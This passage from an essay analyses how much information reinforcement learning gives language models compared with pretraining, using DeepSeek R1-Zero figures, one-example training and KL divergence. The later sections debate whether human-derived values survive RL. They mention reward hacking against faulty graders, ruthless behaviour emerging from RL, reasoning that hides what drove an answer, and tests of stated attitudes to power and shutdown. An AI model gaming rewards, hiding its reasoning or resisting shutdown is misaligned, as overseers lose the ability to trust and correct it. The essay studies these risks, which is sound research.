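or 2 bits at a pass rate of 25%. This is the same as Beirami's count of the task-relevant bits in a demonstration. Under idealized conditions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training leads to the closest successful distribution that the model can represent. SFT may instead move the model towards one particular way of answering. If the model originally wrote a given correct answer once in a thousand attempts, learning to write only that answer takes a KL divergence of about 10 bits. Both models now solve the problem every time, but one has moved five times as far by this measure.

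The choice of answers to train on matters more than the training method. For the image network, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed a set of correct labels that kept the KL divergence as small as possible. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, while SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused more. Both sets of labels gave the network one label per image. Training a language model only on its own correct answers gave results close to GRPO's, so the benefit didn't depend on penalizing wrong answers.

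The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in other tests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO produced smaller KL divergences and less forgetting than SFT, but the correlation between the two across all models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. The paper describes the relationship as not fully understood.

Adapter size also affects how far training moves a model. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained models with one to three billion parameters in short runs and found that the KL divergence from the starting model grew with the adapter's rank. A rank-1 adapter that matches full training on a maths test may therefore lack other changes that full training would have made and that the test doesn't measure.

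### One training problem

Bits received predict improvement least well when a model trains on a single problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one maths problem. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave the same score. Most of the other problems they tried one at a time also raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points or more.

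The run on the wind question used a single problem, but the model wrote 1,024 answers to it at every step, or about 1.6 million over 1,540 steps. At one bit per rollout, the ceiling would be about 1.6 million bits. But every reward depends on the same fact, which is the answer the grader accepts. That answer was 12.8, and the untrained model already gave it in 6.3% of its attempts, so learning that it was the accepted one provides about 4 bits of information. (The accepted answer is slightly wrong, because the correct one is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7.) Those 4 bits can't encode methods for solving so many other competition problems.

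Within 100 steps, the model was solving the wind question almost every time. After that, the rewards carried almost no information, yet the model's average score on six maths tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540.

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the policy gradient, but the model also improved when they trained it with only an entropy term, which encourages it to spread its probability over more tokens. Its MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points, almost three quarters of the rise from 36.0% to 73.6%, with zero bits from a grader. The method also helped a Llama model, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. For some training problems, and for the full set, much of the improvement came from correcting the format of the answers.

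The gains also extended to other subjects. Training on maths problems one at a time raised the model's score on easy school science questions from 48.0% to as much as 55.8%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen maths problem can improve performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects works even better.

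Experiments with steering vectors show how such a small change can affect a whole answer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations at one layer, whatever the input. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), models in which only these vectors were trained by reinforcement learning matched fully trained models on standard maths tests. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that the vector in the last layer mainly changed the first token of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector in the layer before it raised the probability of words that describe a process and symbols that structure an answer. A different first token can lead to a different kind of solution, much as the first few tokens in the parity task determine whether the model works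 through the list or guesses.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering vectors could recover most of the gain from reinforcement learning. A LoRA of the same size recovered noticeably more of the gain from supervised fine-tuning than the vectors did, but this was not the case for reinforcement learning.

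### Stored information and changed behaviour

The results with small adapters are consistent with a low information ceiling. They don't show how low it is, because a small adapter is also enough when the useful change is simple, however much information the training signal carried. Most of the evidence also comes from maths, using models that could already solve many of the problems. Thinking Machines predicted that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's training, but the published tests are much smaller, and a long run that taught many unfamiliar skills might need a much larger adapter.

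The same experiments also show that a small amount of information can have a large effect. An update of 26 bytes can change how a model approaches nearly every maths problem, because the billions of weights from pretraining still do the calculation and the update only selects among things the model can already do. In an untrained network, the same 26 bytes would achieve nothing. The number of bits therefore limits how many different changes training could have made, but not how much the chosen change affects the model's answers.

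Neither conclusion follows from the number of tokens. Morris and colleagues used the same number of rollouts for every adapter size, so no one could have told from the token count alone that 13 parameters would be enough. Adding a thousand filler tokens to each rollout would lower the bits per token without changing the rewards or the adapter capacity required. The token total also doesn't measure how much a model improved. In Gernitis's runs, single grades and a teacher's scores produced very different gains from the same number of rollouts.

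## Whether any exchange rate between the two kinds of token exists

If one token of reinforcement learning were worth a fixed number of pretraining tokens, we could use the token counts from the two stages to calculate how much each contributed to a finished model. DeepSeek published enough about R1-Zero to try this. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so no intermediate training stage complicates the comparison.

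### One model in several units

DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 training steps. *DeepSeek-R1* plots their average length over time but doesn't state a mean for the whole run. Ord reads the plot as a roughly straight rise from 500 to 9,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps, which averages 4,750. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length and rollouts became much longer, so a mean of 5,000 for the run is probably a little low. If rollouts averaged 15,000 tokens from then on, the mean would be about 7,000.

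A mean rollout length of 5,000 tokens gives 27 billion sampled tokens, or 0.18% of the pretraining total, and a mean of 7,000 gives 0.25%. Even if every rollout had reached the maximum length, the share would have been 1.4%.

The number of bits is less certain. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of a grade for the correct answer and a grade for the right format. If each grade was 0 or 1, the sum had three possible values, which raises the ceiling from 1 bit per rollout to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The prompt described the format, so the format grade probably became predictable early on. At 1 bit per rollout and Ord's 3 bits per token of text, the rewards supplied 1/8,000,000 as many bits as pretraining. With Schulman's figure of 1 bit per token, the fraction is 1/2,800,000. If every question had a single correct answer, the lower ceiling for groups of rollouts would make the fraction 1/33,000,000 on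 Ord's figure.

Reinforcement learning's share is much larger when measured in hardware time. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3's full training, including some later fine-tuning, took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 hours, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the journal version of the R1 paper.

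| Unit | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | About 27 billion | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic operations, with N parameters in use | 89 trillion × N | 0.27 trillion × N | 0.3% |
| Chip hours | 2.788 million | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Separate scores | 14.8 trillion | 5.3 million | One part in 2.8 million |
| Bits, at most | 44 trillion | 5.3 million | One part in 8 million |

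The row for operations uses 10N per rollout token, which is the earlier figure of 8N plus 2N for running the reference copy of the model that GRPO uses to penalize drift. The share of chip hours is 12 times larger, probably because generating tokens one after another keeps the chips less busy than processing existing text in parallel.

On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 problems to 23. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

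These figures can produce almost any exchange rate. Measured in bits, one token of text is worth 15,000 rollout tokens, but measured in AIME points gained per token, one rollout token is worth about 2,200 tokens of text. The second calculation attributes the whole gain to reinforcement learning, although it also depended on pretraining, since an untrained network would almost never have earned a reward.

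The comparison also depends on the test. DeepSeek made an assistant, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model by fine-tuning and different reinforcement learning. R1-Zero scored far higher than DeepSeek-V3 on AIME (77.9% against 39.2%) and about the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (88.8% against 88.5%). It scored far lower on following instructions about format (46.6% against 86.1%).

### How the rate changes with the starting point

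If the exchange rate were fixed, so that a rollout token could always replace the same number of text tokens, a developer with a given budget should put everything beyond the minimum needed to start into whichever kind improved the model more per unit of budget. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues instead found that a mixture worked best, and that the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% in the figures given earlier.

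They also fitted a formula to the early part of each reinforcement learning run, before performance levels off:

R(C) = R_ref + B (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and R_ref is the performance at a reference amount C_ref. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, B. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 more units, and going from 10 to 100 takes 90, so the average gain per unit falls tenfold.

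B also depends on pretraining. It grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so a rollout token was worth more in a model pretrained on more games. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text showed the same pattern. The effects of the two kinds of token therefore partly multiply, and no division of the credit between them is correct for every purpose.

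The exchange rate can fall to zero or below. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning barely helped their larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often improved this score more.

How a developer divides rollouts among problems also matters. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the sampling budget and then levels off. It attributes how reinforcement learning scales partly to the interaction between the base model and the choice of prompts, so the same number of tokens can produce different improvements.

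### Ord's scaling curve and its slope

In October 2025, Ord tried to estimate an exchange rate from performance. A chart from OpenAI showed that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised its o1 model's AIME score from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, the compute used to answer each question, raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. Ord combined this with earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. He concluded that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

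He added that such poor scaling fits the small amount of information in each reward. A reader replied that a constant inefficiency can't explain it. Suppose that performance from pretraining is a + b log₁₀ C, and that reinforcement learning needs k times as much compute for the same effect. Its performance is then

a + b log₁₀(C/k) = (a − b log₁₀ k) + b log₁₀ C.

With k = 10,000, the whole line moves down by 4b, but its slope is still b. Ord's estimate requires a slope one third as steep, because six tenfold increases in reinforcement learning produce the same gain as two in pretraining. The slope can be that shallow only if the inefficiency grows as training continues.

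Longer rollouts could make it grow. If their length rises in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, a hundredfold increase in compute yields only ten times as many rewards, as calculated earlier, which halves the slope. If length grows as the number of rollouts to the power m, the slope falls by a factor of m + 1. A fall to one third would require m = 2, which is much faster growth than the linear rise in R1-Zero's plot. The reader suggested that overfitting to the training problems might also flatten the curve, and guessed that the true factor was between 1.5 and 2. Ord agreed that information per token didn't have the right shape to explain the whole effect, though longer rollouts might explain part of it.

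Ord's estimate relates multiples of compute, so even if it is right, it doesn't give an exchange rate per token. When reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. The estimate also rests on a few charts and an uncertain conversion from compute used in answering to pretraining compute.

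### Candidate units

A better unit than the token might give a stable exchange rate. The table shows how two changes common during training affect five candidate units. In the length column, the added tokens are as uncertain as the others but have no effect on success.

| Unit | What it measures | Rollouts double in length | Pass rate falls from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Roughly, arithmetic | Doubles | No change |
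| Rollouts | Graded attempts | No change | No change |
| Reward bits | The most that rewards can reveal about what the grader accepts | No change | Falls 12-fold |
| Tokens weighted by signal-to-noise ratio | How reliably updates point in the average direction | Halves | Falls about 25-fold |
| KL divergence from the starting model | How far the answers have moved | No change, if the starting model would have added similar tokens | Rises from 1 bit to 6.6 for a model that learns to succeed every time |

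Counting tokens is useful for budgeting but doesn't show whether the rewards differed. Counting rollouts avoids giving longer ones more weight, and one participant in the online debate used this count to compare the two stages, with one score per token in pretraining and one per rollout in reinforcement learning. At about 1,000 tokens per rollout, the stages would have equal numbers of scores only if reinforcement learning made up 99.9% of all training tokens. At R1-Zero's 5,000 tokens per rollout, the share would be 99.98%. This comparison gives predicting "the" the same weight as solving a competition problem, and a batch of identical failures the same weight as a batch with useful differences in reward.

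Reward bits account for the pass rate, but they give only an upper limit on what the model could have learned. Weighting tokens by their signal-to-noise ratio comes closer to describing the gradients the optimizer receives, but a reliable update can still be useless, as when a model reliably learns to score well with a faulty grader. The figure in the table also assumes that successes and failures differ as much on hard problems as on easy ones, and Decugis and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't always so.

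KL divergence is the only candidate that looks at the trained model's behaviour. R1-Zero's can't have been tiny. Sorting answers into right and wrong can't increase the divergence between two models, so their answers must differ by at least as much as their pass rates do. For AIME this gives

0.779 log₂(0.779/0.156) + 0.221 log₂(0.221/0.844) ≈ 1.4 bits per answer.

The actual divergence may be far larger, since R1-Zero's answers also became much longer. DeepSeek's penalty on divergence did not cap the total, because the team replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. According to the supplement, the model can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps.

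An untrained network spreads its probability about evenly over roughly 100,000 tokens. Text with 1 bit of uncertainty per token has a KL divergence from that distribution of about 15.6 bits per token, or 78,000 bits for an answer of 5,000 tokens. It would be a mistake to compare 78,000 with 1.4, because nearly all of those bits reflect writing recognizable text at all, and the total grows with every routine token. KL divergence also doesn't account for how much a change in probability matters, so switching from "so" to "hence" can count for as much as switching from honest answers to dishonest ones.

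All five units can be useful for describing a run, but none of them converts into the others at a fixed rate. As the last column shows, this is because a model needs to change more on harder problems, while each reward provides less information about how to change it.

### Information that a model can use

Another objection applies to every count based on Shannon's measure of information, including those above. The measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message may contain everything needed to recover the original and still be useless to someone who can't do the calculation.

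*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure for limited readers, called V-information. V is a family of predictors, such as all the networks of a certain design. The V-information that X carries about Y is the reduction in the best average loss that any predictor in V can reach at guessing Y once it sees X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X),

where each H_V is the lowest achievable loss in bits. If V includes every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a limited family it is usually lower, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out in applying the measure to datasets.

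In the parity task from earlier, the list of 50 numbers carries 1 bit of information about their product. A network that can't multiply them in a single step can use almost none of that bit until it writes out the running products, after which it can use all of it. Writing them out raises the usable information from about 0 bits to 1 without adding any Shannon information.

The data-processing inequality, which gave the ceiling of one bit per rollout, therefore holds for Shannon information but not for V-information. The ceiling still limits how much a model can learn from rewards about an unknown grading rule. It doesn't limit how much existing knowledge the model can learn to use. R1-Zero's base model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek says gave it plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

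V-information doesn't provide a better exchange rate, because it depends on the family of predictors, and training changes what a particular model can extract from a text. A worked proof might carry little usable information early in pretraining and much more later.

### The case that human-derived values persist

People also use these ratios to argue about models' values. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, and so learns how they express kindness, guilt, ambition and loyalty. Some researchers expect much of this to survive reinforcement learning because that stage supplies so little information.

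Byrnes suggests that even if reinforcement learning took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information and, at similar learning rates, 0.01% of the change to the weights. He also imagines a hard task that an untrained model would complete with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If pretraining raises this probability to 0.1% and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, pretraining has provided 322 bits of selection and reinforcement learning has provided 10.

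He also points to the reasoning that models write before they answer. Outcome rewards do not require this reasoning to be readable, so enough reinforcement learning could turn it into something like random tokens. The reasoning remains mostly readable, which suggests to him that imitation still dominates.

To predict text by many different writers, a pretrained model must learn to imitate many kinds of character, or personas. Later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. If that training mostly selects among personas, the assistant's values come from the text that taught the model what helpful people are like. This would explain why narrow training sometimes changes a model's whole manner, because selecting a different persona also brings in that persona's other traits.

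Byrnes doesn't conclude that such models are safe. He expects reinforcement learning to dilute whatever niceness they learned from people, and considers it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of this training has already produced ruthless behaviour. After a reader asked why companies would spend so much on a method that contributed so little, he narrowed his claim to how much information reinforcement learning conveys, rather than how much it contributes to a model's abilities.

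### The case that they erode

The opposing argument starts from the growing budgets for reinforcement learning. A reward for correct answers does nothing to preserve human traits that don't help a model score. Over a long enough run, training should strengthen useful strategies, whether or not a decent person would adopt them, and weaken scruples that lower the score.

A more detailed version concerns abilities beyond the human range. Suppose a model makes many attempts at problems that only the best human experts can solve. Training reinforces the most successful ones, which may be the least like anything in its pretraining text. The parts of the network that are good at predicting ordinary people then get less credit than the parts that produce unusually strong reasoning. If this repeats at each new level of difficulty, the model ends up relying on processes that human text never shaped.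 The pretraining data includes stories about benevolent machines, but human authors wrote what those machines say. It contains no real superhuman agent, so a model can't learn from real examples how a kind one would behave.

On this view, the low number of bits is not reassuring, because values may take few bits to specify. One participant in the debate compared goals and habits of reasoning to a learning algorithm, which fits in a few hundred lines of code. By contrast, much of the information in pretraining concerns facts such as which pastry a particular bakery sells.

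DeepSeek's results include a small example of a human trait eroding. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one passage of reasoning, which people seldom do when writing for a reader. In a separate test, a seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning became steadily less consistent in language as reinforcement learning continued. With an added reward for staying in one language, consistency remained stable, maths performance was about the same, and coding performance was slightly lower.

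### Where both arguments go wrong

In the language consistency test, consistency eroded with one reward and survived with another over the same number of steps, which counts against using the amount of reinforcement learning to measure its effect. The test also weakens the argument from readable reasoning, since developers may have rewarded readability. Reasoning can also stay readable while leaving out what determined the answer. Byrnes replied to a similar objection that he only meant to rule out a total transformation of the model, which is a more modest claim.

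Both arguments rely on unsound inferences from a share of the training signal to a share of the change in weights, and from there to a share of the model's values. The size of an update depends on the learning rate and the gradient as well as the information in the reward. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested, as a first guess, that a token in a successful rollout might move the weights about as much as a token of text.

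The passage from weights to values is worse. Let V be the probability that a model behaves honestly in some situation, and let Δ be the change that reinforcement learning makes to its weights. If the change is small,

change in V ≈ (gradient of V with respect to the weights) · Δ.

The dot product depends on direction, so a large Δ at right angles to the gradient barely changes honesty, while a small Δ along the gradient can change it noticeably.

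A simple model with two personas illustrates the same point in bits. Suppose a model acts as a careful character 90% of the time and a ruthless one 10% of the time. If both solve arithmetic problems equally well, millions of rewards for arithmetic will not, on average, change those proportions. If a different task rewards only the ruthless character, moving to that character entirely takes a KL divergence of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The persona theory therefore explains how human traits could survive a great deal of training, and also how very little training could replace one set of traits with another.

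Bit ceilings do support the narrower conclusion that rewards can't instill a detailed new system of values in a model if describing that system, given what the model already knows, would take more bits than the rewards supply. With 5.3 million bits available, this limit rules out very little, and a goal like "get the highest score" takes hardly any bits to describe.

Growing budgets don't settle the matter either, because reinforcement learning can also bring in human preferences. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used rewards based on such preferences only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. Over the whole stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers its answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. Pretraining text isn't all written by humans, either. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages it used contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

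### Measuring values directly

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured what each method does to traits like these. They took four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, already trained to be helpful and safe, and trained them further on maths or programming with either SFT or GRPO. They then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, flattery, and stated attitudes towards power and being shut down.

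SFT moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average and GRPO by 1.53. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 clearly shifted by more than 5 points after SFT and 3 after GRPO. About half of the SFT shifts were improvements. All three GRPO shifts were in the same Llama model, which became better at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards but invented more facts.

This supports the view that reinforcement learning can leave existing values mostly unchanged, but the number of tokens doesn't explain why. Elcock and colleagues also tested two of the models with a penalty added to SFT for moving away from the starting model. The strongest penalty cut the average shift from 4.68 points to 2.29, even though the training text was the same.

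*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as climate change across stages of training. PPO largely preserved the stances learned during SFT, especially with a stronger penalty on drift. DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling new ones, could strengthen an existing stance considerably. SimPO, a related method, had a smaller effect. The results again depended on the method and the strength of the penalty, which a token count does not measure.

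These studies don't show what happens in the case that worries people most. Elcock and colleagues used small models and tasks with checkable answers, where honesty and success seldom conflict. In some tests, they also asked a model what it would prefer, and its answer may not match what it does when it has tools and a goal.

A more direct test would train several copies of one model from the same checkpoint, separately varying the number of rollouts and whether the reward ever favours deception or other conduct the original model avoids. Researchers would measure behaviour at regular intervals, in realistic tasks unlike the training tasks. If drift grew with the number of rollouts even when the reward never conflicted with the model's values, the size of the budget alone would help predict drift. If drift appeared mainly when the reward conflicted with those values, a developer would learn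 more from examining the rewards than from counting tokens.
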